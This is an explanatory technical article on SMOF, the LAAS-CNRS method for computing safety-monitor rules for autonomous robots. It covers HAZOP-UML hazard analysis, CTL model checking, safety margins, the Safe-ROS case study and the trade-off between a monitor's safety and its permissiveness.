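# Synthesising safety rules for monitors from formal specifications of safety and task goals

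## What a safety monitor does and why its rules are hard to write

A safety monitor is an independent component that observes a robot or other autonomous system while it operates and intervenes to keep it out of dangerous states. It only applies a list of safety rules, each pairing a situation with a reaction. Engineers have mostly written these rules ad hoc. *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, from the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse, outlines a way to compute them from a formal specification instead. The laboratory's method and the tool that implements it are both called SMOF (Safety Monitoring Framework).

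The specification must state both what may never happen and what the system must stay able to do, because either demand is easy to meet alone. If a delivery robot's monitor keeps the brakes on at all times, the robot will never run anyone over, but it will never deliver anything either. If the monitor hardly ever acts, the robot can do its work but has little protection when something goes wrong. A monitor's permissiveness is the degree to which it leaves the system able to reach the states it needs.

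### Why the monitor stands apart from the controller

In July 2016, a Knightscope security robot patrolling a shopping centre in Silicon Valley failed to detect a toddler who had fallen to the ground and drove into the child. A year later, a robot of the same model fell down a flight of stairs into a fountain in Washington. Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, uses the two accidents to show how varied the failures of such machines are. Developers can try to prevent faults through careful design and remove others through verification, but some will remain. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking*, an early paper on the Toulouse method, calls the zero-fault objective hardly attainable for software this complex. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, judge that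 testing and simulation alone do not provide enough evidence to certify an autonomous robot. A monitor is therefore a form of fault tolerance, in which engineers accept that the controller will sometimes be wrong and try to keep its errors from doing harm.

Designers can build a monitor into the control software, where it has access to plans and intermediate results and can block a bad request or switch to a backup planner. But a fault in the control software may then disable or mislead the monitor. An independent monitor avoids this by having its own means of observing and acting, and preferably its own hardware. Tomatis and colleagues (2003), whose work Masson reviews, ran an autonomous tour guide for five months with such a monitor among its safety mechanisms. Woodman and colleagues (2012) built a partly independent monitor. It filters commands to the actuators but uses the same information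 about the environment as the controller, so a sensor error that misleads the controller can also mislead the monitor.

An independent monitor is the last barrier when everything else has failed, so engineers keep it simple enough to certify to a high standard. This limits what it can detect. It often only compares a few sensor values with fixed thresholds, whereas a monitor inside the controller could predict how a whole scene will develop.

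A monitor also has few ways to act. According to LAAS-CNRS, many existing monitors can do little more than cut the power irreversibly. Cutting power can itself be unsafe. Malm and colleagues (2010) found that most accidents in human-robot interaction involve a machine crushing a person against an object, and a robot that shuts down at that moment keeps the person pinned. Arora and colleagues (2015) gave a helicopter's safety system more options by computing a library of emergency trajectories in advance, so that the system only has to pick one. But as Masson points out, someone then has to certify the component that flies the trajectory, and the monitor loses some of the simplicity that made it trustworthy.

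### Rules, and what goes wrong when people write them by hand

A safety rule has the form "if this is observed, do that", such as "if the platform goes too fast, brake". It assigns one or more interventions (actions the monitor can take) to a state that is one step away from danger. A safety invariant is a condition on observable variables that must always hold, such as "the speed stays below the limit". A strategy is the full set of rules that protects one safety invariant.

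A single rule of this kind is easy to write, but a robot in an unstructured environment faces many hazards from many sources, and the rules must specify which intervention to trigger, and when, for each one. *SMOF*, the journal paper on the Toulouse method, says that specifying these rules is crucial and that researchers have hardly explored how to do it.

Rules that are sensible on their own can also conflict. For example, one rule might make a self-driving car brake when it gets too close to the car in front, while another makes it speed up when the car behind gets too close. In dense traffic both conditions can hold at once, and the rules then require the car to brake and speed up at the same time. Masson warns that such a conflict can create a new hazard or reopen a route to a dangerous state that one of the rules was meant to close. Anyone who writes rules one hazard at a time will miss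 this unless they also check the rules together.

Hardly anyone checks what the rules stop the robot from doing, and this is the omission that matters most for permissiveness. A hazard analysis produces a list of things to avoid, so a rule that avoids them looks finished. Masson found that earlier work rarely explored the balance between safety and function. Wagner and colleagues (2008) did study it for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, but they aimed to reduce false alarms and did not count the operating time lost to justified shutdowns. Such losses are a bigger problem for a robot working far from any operator than for a laboratory. Kane and Koopman (2013) proposed tolerating brief violations and trying a soft stop before a hard one. However, their soft stop runs inside the controller, so it is unavailable if the controller fails.

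A requirement such as "the robot must keep the ability to move" has to be written in a form that a program can check. In an example from LAAS-CNRS, a mobile robot must always retain the possibility of reaching states in which its speed is not zero. The words "always" and "possibility" correspond to two operators of a formal logic.

### States, transitions and two operators

Take a cart with three states: *stopped*, *moving* and *too fast*. It starts in *stopped*. A transition is a step that the cart can take from one state to the next:

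- from *stopped*, it can stay where it is or start moving;
- from *moving*, it can hold its speed, stop, or accelerate to *too fast*;
- from *too fast*, it can only remain in *too fast*.

*Too fast* is a catastrophic state because it breaks the safety invariant. The last line reflects the model's convention that catastrophic states are irreversible. A path is any infinite sequence of states that follows the transitions. Most states allow several next steps, so the cart's possible futures branch like a tree.

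Computation tree logic (CTL) is a language for stating what must or can happen along these branching futures. EF(*p*) means that at least one path from the present state contains a state in which *p* holds, counting the present state itself. AG(*p*) means that *p* holds now and in every state on every path from here. The E stands for "there exists a path", A for "on all paths", F for "at some point in the future" and G for "globally". The operators can be nested, so AG(EF(*moving*)) means that whatever state the cart reaches, there is still a way to get it moving.

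A model checker is a program that exhaustively tests a formal model against such a property. To check EF(*moving*), it can start with the set {*moving*}, add every state that has a transition into the set, and repeat until the set stops growing. Here the set stops growing at {*stopped*, *moving*}, because *too fast* leads only to itself. The starting state is in the set, so EF(*moving*) holds for the cart. AG(EF(*moving*)) requires every state the cart can reach to be in the set. It fails because the cart can reach *too fast*, which is not in the set.

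In the model, a monitor removes transitions. A monitor that permanently locks the brakes removes the transition from *stopped* to *moving*, while one that limits acceleration removes only the transition from *moving* to *too fast*.

| Version of the cart | AG(not *too fast*) | EF(*moving*) | AG(EF(*moving*)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | false | true | false |
| Brakes always locked | true | false | false |
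| Acceleration limited | true | true | true |

A designer who checks only the safety property, AG(not *too fast*), cannot tell the cart with locked brakes from the one with limited acceleration. The two carts differ in the EF columns.

SMOF builds on an existing model checker, NuSMV, according to LAAS-CNRS's project page. In model checking, the number of states can explode as a model gains variables, and modelling mistakes are easy to make, so a proof about the model may not hold for the machine. The technique suits an independent monitor because the monitor's model can be coarse. It has to distinguish safe from unsafe situations but can leave out how the controller plans.

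### Verdicts, edited sequences and active monitors

Computer scientists also use "monitor" for two techniques other than the active safety monitor, and the literature on them contains an idea close to permissiveness.

In runtime verification, a tool generates a monitor from a property, and developers instrument the system so that it emits events. The monitor reads the events of a run, either live or from a log, and returns a verdict on whether the run satisfies the property. Unlike model checking, which examines all the paths of a model, runtime verification examines one run of the real system and needs no model. The verdict does not itself change the system's behaviour, but the system may use it to start a recovery.

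Runtime enforcement can block, delay or insert events during a run so that the resulting sequence satisfies a required property. For instance, if a gripper must close before the arm lifts, the enforcement mechanism can hold back the lift command until the close command has gone through.

*On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) sets two conditions for proper enforcement. It must be sound, meaning that the system satisfies the property once the monitor is attached, and transparent, meaning that the monitor does not alter a system that already satisfied the property. Soundness alone is a weak condition because it puts no limit on how much the monitor interferes. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) gives an extreme example. If the empty sequence counts as valid and as equivalent to every other sequence, a monitor can enforce any property by always outputting the empty sequence,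 which is equivalent to always braking. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) observes that transparency protects only systems that satisfy the property, and permits any amount of interference with a system that could violate it. The paper adds a stricter condition, eventual transparency, to regulate enforcement in those cases too.

Unlike enforcement, which works on events, an active safety monitor watches state quantities such as speed and distance and acts on the machine to keep them within bounds. Reordering events is of little use here, because a monitor cannot hold back a physical event, such as the robot reaching a wall, and release it later. The monitor also has to act early, within a safety margin wide enough for it to detect the danger and react in time. This rules out strict transparency, because a monitor that brakes at 90 per cent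 of the speed limit will also brake on correct runs in which the controller would have slowed down by itself at 95 per cent. Shields, which correct a controller's actions as little as possible, come closer to transparency. For a monitor with a margin, a more workable requirement is that the robot can still reach the states it needs despite the monitor's interventions.

### A recent example: Safe-ROS

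Many robots run on ROS, the Robot Operating System, which is middleware through which software components exchange messages. Researchers have applied event-based techniques to it; *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026), for example, covers runtime monitoring and enforcement for ROS 2 actions. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) instead built a separate safety system for a four-wheeled inspection robot, the AgileX Scout Mini, intended for nuclear sites.

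Their architecture has a control side and a safety side. The control side uses the standard ROS navigation software, which plans a path from laser-scanner (LiDAR) data and issues velocity commands. The safety side consists of "safety instrumented functions", a term from the nuclear and chemical industries for components that each take a specific action when a specific hazardous condition arises. A small program, the orchestrator, sits between the two sides and the motors. It normally forwards the velocity commands, but replaces them with zero when the safety side sends a stop signal.

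So far there is one safety function, and its single requirement is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The team wrote the function as a cognitive agent, a program whose "beliefs" are stored facts that trigger plans. The agent's only plan is to send the stop signal and record the fact *stopped* when the fact *too close* arrives from the scanner data.

The team then translated the requirement into G(*too close* → F *stopped*), a formula of linear temporal logic, which describes single paths and has no operator for "there exists a path". The formula means that whenever the robot is too close, it will eventually be stopped. AJPF, a model checker for agent programs, confirmed that the agent satisfies this property. The team also modelled the orchestrator in the verification language Dafny and proved that it outputs zero velocity whenever a stop is requested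 and otherwise passes commands on unchanged. Passing commands on unchanged is a modest transparency guarantee for single commands.

In simulation, the robot had to visit three inspection points in a nuclear store and return. The safety function activated so often that the team retuned the navigation software, but it still activated several times afterwards. In the laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and the robot stopped every time. These tests support using a monitor, since the standard planner kept bringing the robot too close to objects. However, the paper does not report the number of trials, so the tests provide little evidence of how reliably the robot stops.

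Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor shares a computer and a LiDAR with the system it checks, so the independence that justifies such a monitor is still a goal for the final deployment. They also acknowledge that AJPF cannot express explicit times, so "immediately" in the requirement became "at some point" in the proof. This weakens the requirement considerably, since a robot moving at half a metre per second covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second. The proof also covers only what the agent has recorded. The agent stores *stopped* right after sending the signal, and the proof does not cover sensor errors, message delays or actuator faults. Stopping is not always safe either, because the robot may come to rest in a hazardous place, and the team claims no guarantee for the system as a whole. They concede that a hardware cut-off could do what the agent does now, but they chose an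 agent because they want to add behaviour that simple hardware cannot provide, such as driving back to a door.

The single requirement also doesn't cover what the robot must remain able to do, so a robot that never moved would satisfy it. While a stop is in force, the orchestrator overrides every velocity command, including one to reverse. None of the properties the team proved guarantees that a robot stopped in front of a wall can drive away again.

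## Modelling hazards, safety margins and interventions

Before a program can compute a monitor's rules, engineers must describe what could go wrong, what the robot can physically do and how the monitor can intervene. In SMOF, they start with a long table of possible mishaps and end up writing a few lines of code for each hazard.

### Finding the hazards

SMOF takes its hazards from a HAZOP-UML analysis. HAZOP (short for "hazard operability") dates from the 1970s and is common in the process industries. A team combines each parameter of a plant with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For example, "temperature" with "more" means the temperature is too high, and "flow" with "reverse" means a product flows backwards. The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation, and for safeguards against it.

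The quality of the study depends on the choice of parameters, which are not obvious for a robot that helps someone out of a chair. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, takes them from diagrams in UML (Unified Modeling Language), a graphical notation for describing software and systems. A use case diagram shows what people do with the robot, and each use case comes with conditions that must hold before, during or after it. A sequence diagram shows the messages that pass between person and robot in one scenario, such as a gesture or a push on a handle. A state machine shows the robot's operating modes.

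The analyst applies the guide words to each element of the diagrams in turn. One of Guiochet's robots is a motorised walking frame that helps elderly patients stand up, walk and sit down. Its "standing up" use case has nine conditions, and six guide words apply to each, so this use case alone yields 54 possible deviations. Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016), in *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, show similar entries for a factory robot with an arm.

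| Robot | Element | Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking frame | Condition: the robot is in front of the patient | No | The patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position | Excessive effort, fall |
| Walking frame | Condition: the battery charge is sufficient | No | The robot starts lifting with too little charge and stops midway | Loss of balance, fall |
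| Walking frame | Condition: the battery charge is sufficient | Other than | The charge is sufficient but the robot's estimate is wrong, so it refuses to start | Confused patient, no injury |
| Factory robot | Message: the robot presents its gripper to the user | Later | The user is no longer paying attention | The gripper hits the user |
| Factory robot | Message: calculate the arm's trajectory | No (parameter) | The calculation ignores the need to keep the box level | Parts fall on someone |

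The analyst also records how severe each result is, what might cause it and what the designers should do about it. Many deviations are harmless, and many others lead to the same hazard, so the final list of hazards is much shorter than the table.

Guiochet reports on applications to the walking frame and two mobile factory robots. For each robot, a single analyst did most of the work, which took less than half a person-month. The final lists contained 16, 21 and 28 hazards. For the walking frame, the analyst found every hazard that a workshop with robotics experts had found, and some that the workshop had missed, such as the frame getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency.

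This comparison cannot reveal hazards that both methods missed, and Guiochet does not claim that the method finds every hazard. The method covers only hazards linked to the robot's tasks, so it leaves out electrocution and explosions, and the diagrams do not include conditions such as poor lighting. The results also seem to depend a good deal on the analyst. On one factory robot, the analyst found a concrete meaning for 589 of 1,397 message deviations (42 per cent). On the other, a different analyst found one for only 87 of 2,196 (4 per cent), although Guiochet considers the projects similar in complexity. If the analyst overlooks a hazard, the monitor will have no rule for it.

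### From a hazard to a safety invariant

Engineers then restate each hazard as the violation of a safety invariant. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* defines an invariant as a necessary and sufficient condition for avoiding the hazardous situation. The condition must be sufficient so that the accident cannot happen while the invariant holds, and necessary so that the monitor does not intervene to prevent situations that are not dangerous.

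Some hazards translate directly into formal conditions. The hazard of falling parts, in the last row of the table, becomes the invariant that a gripped box must not tilt beyond a certain angle. "The robot enters a prohibited zone" becomes a condition on the distance to the zone, which the monitor can calculate from the robot's position.

Other hazards do not correspond directly to anything the monitor can measure. For a robot that inspects runway lights at night, Masson considered the hazard that nobody could clear the runway for an emergency landing. She reasoned that the operator can fetch the robot if its location is known, and that its location is known as long as the robot can transmit it. The invariant therefore became "the robot must not move while communication is down". This condition is weaker than the original requirement, since an operator who knows where the robot is may still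 not reach it in time. Masson notes that no method exists for deriving such a condition from a hazard, and that this step relies on the expertise of the person doing it.

A monitor can handle a hazard only if it can observe something relevant and intervene. For the runway robot, only four of the ten most critical hazards met both conditions. Among the others, the control tower decides whether a runway is open to planes, so an operating rule covers that hazard, while falling debris is addressed through the robot's mechanical design. If an important hazard is excluded only because a sensor or actuator is missing, the designers may still be able to add one, because they can apply SMOF before the design is complete.

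SMOF also restricts the form of the invariant, concentrating on conditions that compare observable variables with fixed thresholds, such as a speed with a maximum speed. Many existing monitors use such thresholds, and a model checker can handle them easily.

### From variables to states

The monitor's model can group the infinitely many possible speeds into a few classes. If a factory robot has an arm on a mobile base, the arm may hit someone when it sticks out while the base is moving fast, because the base's obstacle sensor does not account for the arm. The invariant is that the arm must be folded or the speed must be below a limit V₀.

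The limit cuts the speed into two classes, below V₀ and at or above it. The engineers then cut the lower class again to make room for a safety margin, a band of width *m* just below the limit. This gives three classes, numbered 0 (below V₀ − *m*), 1 (in the margin) and 2 (at or above V₀). The arm has two classes, folded and extended. A state is a combination of one class from each variable, so this model has 3 × 2 = 6 states:

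| | Speed class 0 | Speed class 1 | Speed class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arm folded** | safe | warning | warning |
| **Arm extended** | safe | warning | catastrophic |

A state is catastrophic if it breaks the invariant. A warning state satisfies the invariant, but the robot could reach a catastrophic state from it in one step. All other states are safe. Every path from a safe state to a catastrophic one therefore passes through a warning state, where the monitor has a chance to intervene. The engineers only have to define the catastrophic states, and the tool works out the warning states.

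When the arm is folded and the speed is in the margin, the robot is in a warning state because the model allows the speed to rise and the arm to extend in the same step, and these two changes together would put it in danger.

The arm has no safety margin because its sensor reports only "folded" or "extended", with no value in between to serve as an early warning. The monitor therefore has to act before the arm moves. *Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems* (Mekki-Mokhtar, Blanquart and colleagues, 2012) sets out when a margin exists and proposes an alternative for when it does not.

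Each added variable multiplies the number of states by its number of classes, so five variables with three classes each give 243 states. The Toulouse team therefore builds a separate model for each invariant, which keeps each model small enough for a person to check. They then compare the resulting strategies for conflicts.

### Which steps the robot can take

In the model checker NuSMV, the modelled robot can go from any state to any other until engineers add constraints to remove the physically impossible steps.

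The most common constraint is continuity. A speed cannot go from class 0 to class 2 without passing through class 1, so at each step the class number stays the same or changes by one. Without this constraint, every non-catastrophic state in the example would be a warning state, so the margin would serve no purpose.

A step in the model has no fixed duration, but continuity still requires the real monitor to read its sensors often enough to detect the robot inside the margin. Suppose a faulty motor accelerates the robot at 3 m/s² and the monitor reads the speed every 0.1 seconds. The speed can rise by 0.3 m/s between readings, so the robot might cross a margin narrower than 0.3 m/s without the monitor detecting it.

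A dependency constraint links two variables. For example, a robot's distance to a prohibited zone cannot change while the robot is standing still. In SMOF's notation, if the speed *v* is zero now and at the next step, the distance *d* stays the same:

`v=0 & next(v)=0 → next(d)=d`

Engineers may overlook such a link or be unable to express it with the classes they have chosen. The model then contains steps that the real robot cannot take. The safety result still holds, because if no path in the model leads to a catastrophe, no real path does either. But the extra steps can make a strategy look more permissive than it is. Permissiveness requires that a path to some useful state exists, and the path that the model checker finds may be one the robot cannot take.

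As in the cart example, the model cannot leave a catastrophic state, and SMOF's modelling template adds this constraint automatically. A robot that has hit someone can slow down afterwards, but this does not undo the injury. The constraint also means that a path to a useful state does not count if it passes through an accident. It does not restrict successful strategies, since they prevent the robot from ever reaching a catastrophic state.

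### Describing what the monitor can do

An intervention in SMOF has three parts:

- The **static precondition** is a condition on the state in which the monitor applies the intervention. A lock that keeps an arm from extending is useful only if the arm is still folded.
- The **sequential precondition** is a condition on the state just before the monitor triggers the intervention. It covers interventions whose success depends on how the robot got to where it is.
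- The **effect** is a constraint on the next state. It removes some of the transitions that the robot could otherwise take.

If a precondition is false, the engineers cannot count on the effect. Three interventions from Toulouse case studies look like this:

| Intervention | Static precondition | Sequential precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the arm | The arm is folded | None | The arm stays folded |
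| Brake at a speed limit | None | The speed was below the margin | The speed class does not increase |
| Stop at a prohibited zone | None | The robot was far from the zone | The speed becomes zero |

In SMOF, an inhibition, or interlock, prevents a change, such as when the monitor locks the arm. A safety action, such as braking, can change the robot's state and bring it back to safety. Neither kind of intervention adds transitions, because the unmonitored model already contains everything the robot can physically do. An intervention usually constrains only one variable, so the arm can still fold while the monitor is braking.

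The team's early model of braking was more optimistic. In *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking*, an intervention had a single precondition, and braking lowered the speed by one class at every step. In Masson's version for the speed limit, braking only keeps the speed from rising into the next class, and only if the monitor brakes in time. This is easier to guarantee on a real machine.

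### The speed limit from start to finish

Masson's simplest example is a robot that must not exceed a maximum speed. The engineer writes three declarations.

`VAR v : Continuity(0, 2, 0);`

This declares the speed *v* as a continuous variable with classes from 0 to 2, starting at 0. Class 0 lies below the margin, class 1 is the margin and class 2 starts at the maximum speed.

`DEFINE cata := v=2;`

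This makes class 2 catastrophic.

`VAR brake: Interv(TRUE, v=0, next(v)!=v+1);`

This describes the brake. `TRUE` means there is no static precondition. The sequential precondition is that *v* was 0 in the previous state, and the effect is that *v* does not increase.

The resulting model has three states:

| Current class | Possible next classes without a monitor | Possible next classes with the rule |
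|---|---|---|
| 0 (safe) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 (warning) | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| 2 (catastrophic) | 2 | never reached |

Without a monitor, the robot is unsafe because it can go from *v* = 0 to 1 to 2. The only warning state is *v* = 1 and the only intervention is the brake, so the two candidate strategies are to brake at *v* = 1 or do nothing. Only braking removes the step from 1 to 2.

Braking is a valid choice only if its sequential precondition holds. The robot starts in class 0 and cannot leave class 2, so it can enter class 1 only from class 0. The precondition therefore holds every time the brake comes on. It applies only at the moment of triggering, so it does not have to hold again if the robot stays in class 1 for several steps with the brake already on.

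The strategy is therefore a single rule, "brake when *v* = 1". It prevents the robot from reaching the maximum speed but still lets it move between classes 0 and 1 in both directions.

The precondition is there because brakes take time to work. Suppose that the maximum speed is 3 m/s and the margin starts at 2 m/s. Suppose also that a fault is accelerating the robot at 3 m/s² and that 0.2 seconds pass before the brakes take hold. During this time the robot gains 0.6 m/s. If the monitor triggers the brakes at 2 m/s, the speed peaks at 2.6 m/s and the invariant holds. If it triggers them at 2.8 m/s, the speed reaches 3.4 m/s and the invariant fails. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

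Both 2 m/s and 2.8 m/s belong to class 1, so the monitor cannot determine from the current class alone whether there is still time to brake. But if the speed was in class 0 one step earlier, the robot has just entered the margin and has almost its full width left. A strategy that let the robot cruise inside the margin before braking would violate the precondition.

### How wide the margin must be

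The class numbers are not measurements in metres or seconds, so the model checker cannot verify that a margin is wide enough. Engineers have to check this with a separate worst-case calculation.

The following calculation is a constructed example. It uses a maximum robot speed of 1.4 m/s and a pedestrian walking speed of about 5 km/h, both from Masson's runway robot, and assumes a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a braking deceleration of 2 m/s².

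1. During the reaction time, the robot travels 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.28 m.
2. While braking, it travels 1.4² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.49 m.
3. The robot therefore needs 0.28 + 0.49 = 0.77 m to stop.
4. Braking takes 1.4 ÷ 2 = 0.7 seconds, so 0.9 seconds pass before the robot is at rest.
5. A person walking towards it at 5 km/h, or about 1.39 m/s, covers about 1.25 m in that time.

The monitor must therefore trigger the stop when the person is about 2.02 m away. The person's movement accounts for more than half of this distance, so a calculation based only on the robot's braking would give less than half the distance needed.

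The result is also sensitive to how quickly the robot can decelerate. If a wet surface halved the deceleration to 1 m/s², the robot would need 1.26 m and 1.6 seconds to stop. The person would cover about 2.22 m in that time, so the necessary distance would grow to about 3.48 m.

Engineers cannot simply choose a very large margin, because the monitor intervenes inside it. The wider the margin, the more often the monitor will interrupt a robot that has to work near people or objects. In Masson's case, an operating rule that bans vehicles from the runway while the robot is working helped to keep the distance short, because the calculation only has to allow for pedestrians.

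### Assumptions behind the guarantee

When the model checker confirms that a strategy is safe, the result applies to the real robot only under three assumptions.

*Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* assumes that the entire monitor is free of faults and its sensors are perfect, and relies on redundancy and conventional verification to achieve this in practice. Casimiro and colleagues (2014), whose work Masson reviews, relax this assumption a little with a safety kernel that adjusts the safety distance when it detects a faulty distance sensor.

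The assumption is much harder to defend if an observation comes from machine learning, such as a neural network that recognises people in camera images. *Towards safety monitoring of ML-based perception tasks of autonomous systems* warns that such a model can be wrong even when it reports 99 per cent confidence. Such perception may need its own monitor, and *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the research on building one.

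The interventions must also work as described. A brake that holds the robot on level ground may not hold it on a steep ramp or against a motor stuck at full power, so engineers have to design it for the steepest slope and the highest motor torque they expect. Interlocks have to take effect almost instantly, because they are modelled as having no delay. Actions such as braking take time, so the safety margin has to be large enough to cover the delay.

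Finally, the model must not omit any step that the real robot can take. SMOF allows the controller to issue any command at any time, so a software fault cannot by itself produce a step that the model lacks. However, the constraints that engineers add can mistakenly exclude steps that the robot can take.

The Toulouse team's factory robot, for example, carries boxes on its base and has to keep to a lower speed limit while a box is there, because the box could slide off. The monitor can detect a box but cannot stop one from arriving. In the first model a box could appear at any moment, so the robot could stay safe only by keeping to the lower limit even when its base was empty. The team therefore added the constraint that only the robot's own gripper can put a box on the base, which matches the rules of the workplace. With this constraint, the tool found strategies that let the empty robot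 drive faster. The team points out that these strategies do not cover a worker who breaks the rules and places a box on the robot by hand. If this happens while the robot is driving fast, it goes straight into a catastrophic state through a step missing from the model.

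## Permissiveness as reachability

With a model of the robot and its interventions, engineers can test a candidate strategy by deleting the transitions it blocks and checking which states the robot can still reach. The safety test is AG(not *cata*), where *cata* is true in every catastrophic state. Masson and colleagues briefly define a strategy as permissive if the non-catastrophic states are reachable. This definition doesn't specify where the robot starts, and SMOF offers two versions of it.

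### Two formulas

Both forms of permissiveness apply to every non-catastrophic state *s*. Simple permissiveness, EF(*s*), means that the robot can reach *s* from its initial state. Universal permissiveness, AG(EF(*s*)), means that it can reach *s* from any state it can get to. SMOF requires universal permissiveness by default, and the tool generates the formulas automatically.

The model of the factory robot's arm and speed has six states, one of them catastrophic, so there are five formulas of each kind, one for each non-catastrophic state. Under a safe strategy, universal permissiveness requires a path from each of these five states to each of the other four, or 20 connections. A strategy may cut some of the paths from one state to another as long as it leaves at least one.

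Catastrophic states are irreversible by convention, so no path leads out of them. AG(EF(*s*)) therefore fails whenever the robot can reach one, and any strategy that passes this universal test is also safe. A robot with no monitor fails the test for the same reason, which is odd for a measure of how much a monitor restricts the robot. Masson avoids this by counting the empty strategy as permissive by default. Simple permissiveness does not imply safety, because EF(*s*) can hold for a robot that can also reach a catastrophic state.

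*Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* also defined a third, stricter version, continuous reachability, written AG(EF(*s* and EG(*s*))). EG(*p*) means that *p* holds now and forever after along some path. The robot must therefore be able to reach *s* and remain there, since it can hardly carry out a task in a state it has to leave at once. Under the paper's early model of braking, the robot can enter the margin but cannot stay in it. The paper treats this loss as acceptable and notes that safety usually reduces permissiveness, particularly the continuous kind. Masson's later account keeps only the simple and universal versions. In its instructions for the tool, LAAS-CNRS still calls these two checks "reduced permissiveness".

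### The versatile robot

None of these formulas refers to a task. SMOF instead assumes that a versatile robot has to operate in many different states, and that it can do its work if it can move freely among them.

Engineers can apply this assumption early in a design, before anyone has settled exactly what the robot will do, and they cannot forget a task because they do not have to list any. If the robot can always reach every non-catastrophic state, it can always reach the ones a task requires, provided that the model distinguishes the states that matter to the task.

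But most robots do not need to reach every state that they physically can. Suppose that the robot from the braking example, with its limit of 3 m/s and a margin that starts at 2 m/s, normally cruises at 1 m/s. A monitor that never let it exceed 2 m/s would not interfere with its normal operation. Yet the robot could no longer reach the margin, a non-catastrophic state represented in the model by *v* = 1, so AG(EF(*v* = 1)) would fail and the monitor would not satisfy universal permissiveness. *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems*, a 2018 paper in which the Toulouse team revised its definition, uses the speed limit to argue that the generic requirement is too strict.

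SMOF would not propose this monitor, because its rules act only in warning states and cannot stop a slow robot from speeding up into the margin. The problem does arise in models with several warning states, where braking in one can make another unreachable. Masson found this on the factory robot. With the brake as the only intervention, a safe strategy existed, but SMOF rejected it because the robot could no longer drive above the speed limit with its arm folded. She doubts that the robot needs that state to carry objects around a workshop.

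### Weakening the requirement

An engineer whose strategy fails the universal test can switch SMOF to simple permissiveness, but this does not help with unneeded states. Simple permissiveness still applies to every non-catastrophic state, so a robot that can never enter the margin also fails EF(*v* = 1). Masson reports that switching to simple permissiveness produced no strategy for the factory robot's arm or for her runway robot's collision hazard.

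What simple permissiveness does allow is an intervention with permanent consequences. Suppose a robot must stay out of a prohibited zone, and the monitor can only bring it to a full stop. The model records whether the robot is far from the zone, close to it or inside it, and whether it is moving. The strategy is to stop the robot as soon as it gets close:

1. The robot starts far from the zone, at rest.
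2. It sets off, still far from the zone.
3. It gets close while moving, and the monitor triggers the stop.
4. It comes to rest close to the zone. Its distance cannot change while it stands still, so it remains close and the monitor keeps it stopped.

These are the model's four non-catastrophic states, and the robot can reach all of them from the start. The strategy therefore satisfies simple permissiveness, but it does not satisfy universal permissiveness because the robot cannot get from the fourth state to any of the others. In practice, someone has to move the robot to an authorised area and restart it.

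That loss may be acceptable for staying out of the zone, but simple permissiveness doesn't show the engineers how much they are losing. Masson points out that they cannot distinguish a strategy that sacrifices a single state from one under which every state is reachable only from the start. They can check a four-state model by drawing its graph, but not a large one.

Another option is to keep the universal formula but apply it only to safe states. This test would accept the monitor that holds the robot below 2 m/s. However, the runway robot measures lights by passing a sensor just above them, and being that close to an object is a warning state. A monitor that kept the robot away from the lights would therefore pass the test, even though the robot could no longer measure them.

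This option has a second difficulty. In the speed model, the only safe state is *v* = 0, which covers every speed below 2 m/s, including standstill. A robot with permanently locked brakes is always in that state, so AG(EF(*v* = 0)) holds. Requiring the robot to be able to approach its speed limit serves no purpose in itself, but in this model it is what rules out the locked brakes.

| What the monitor does | Effect on the robot's work | Universal | Simple | Universal, safe states only |
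|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes when the speed enters the margin | None | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Never lets the speed enter the margin | None | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Locks the brakes permanently | Ends it | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Stops the robot for good near a prohibited zone | Ends it once the robot gets too close | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Keeps the runway robot away from the lights | Ends it | rejects | rejects | accepts |

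In these examples, universal permissiveness never accepts a monitor that ends the robot's work. It is wrong only in the second row, where it rejects a harmless monitor.

### What a robot can do and what it will do

*Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* calls its permissiveness formulas "liveness properties". Computer scientists usually reserve this term for a stronger requirement, that something good must eventually happen. A liveness requirement for a delivery robot might be that it keeps making deliveries for as long as it runs. In CTL this is AG(AF(*deliver*)), where AF(*p*) means that *p* holds at some point on every path from the present state. AG(EF(*deliver*)) only requires that a path to a delivery always exists.

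The cart with limited acceleration shows the difference. It satisfies AG(EF(*moving*)), since it can set off whenever it has stopped, but not AG(AF(*moving*)), since it can also stay in *stopped* forever.

Requiring a monitor to satisfy the stronger formula would be unreasonable, because SMOF makes no assumption about the controller, which may crash and never send another command. The monitor can keep movement possible, but after a crash it could guarantee movement only by driving the robot itself, and forcing a robot to move because its controller has failed would be hazardous.

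The drawback is that a strategy can pass the test while the robot gets nothing done. For example, a robot may have stopped in front of a wall, with a monitor that blocks forward motion but allows reversing. AG(EF(*moving*)) holds because a path back to work exists. But if the navigation software keeps planning a route straight ahead, the monitor will block every attempt and the robot will stay where it is.

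The path may also depend on other people. The model's transitions include everything that can change, so if a robot has stopped for a pedestrian, the pedestrian's departure counts as an available step. EF is then true even if the pedestrian actually stays. The formula also puts no limit on path length, so it is true both for a robot that can go straight to its destination and for one that needs an hour-long detour.

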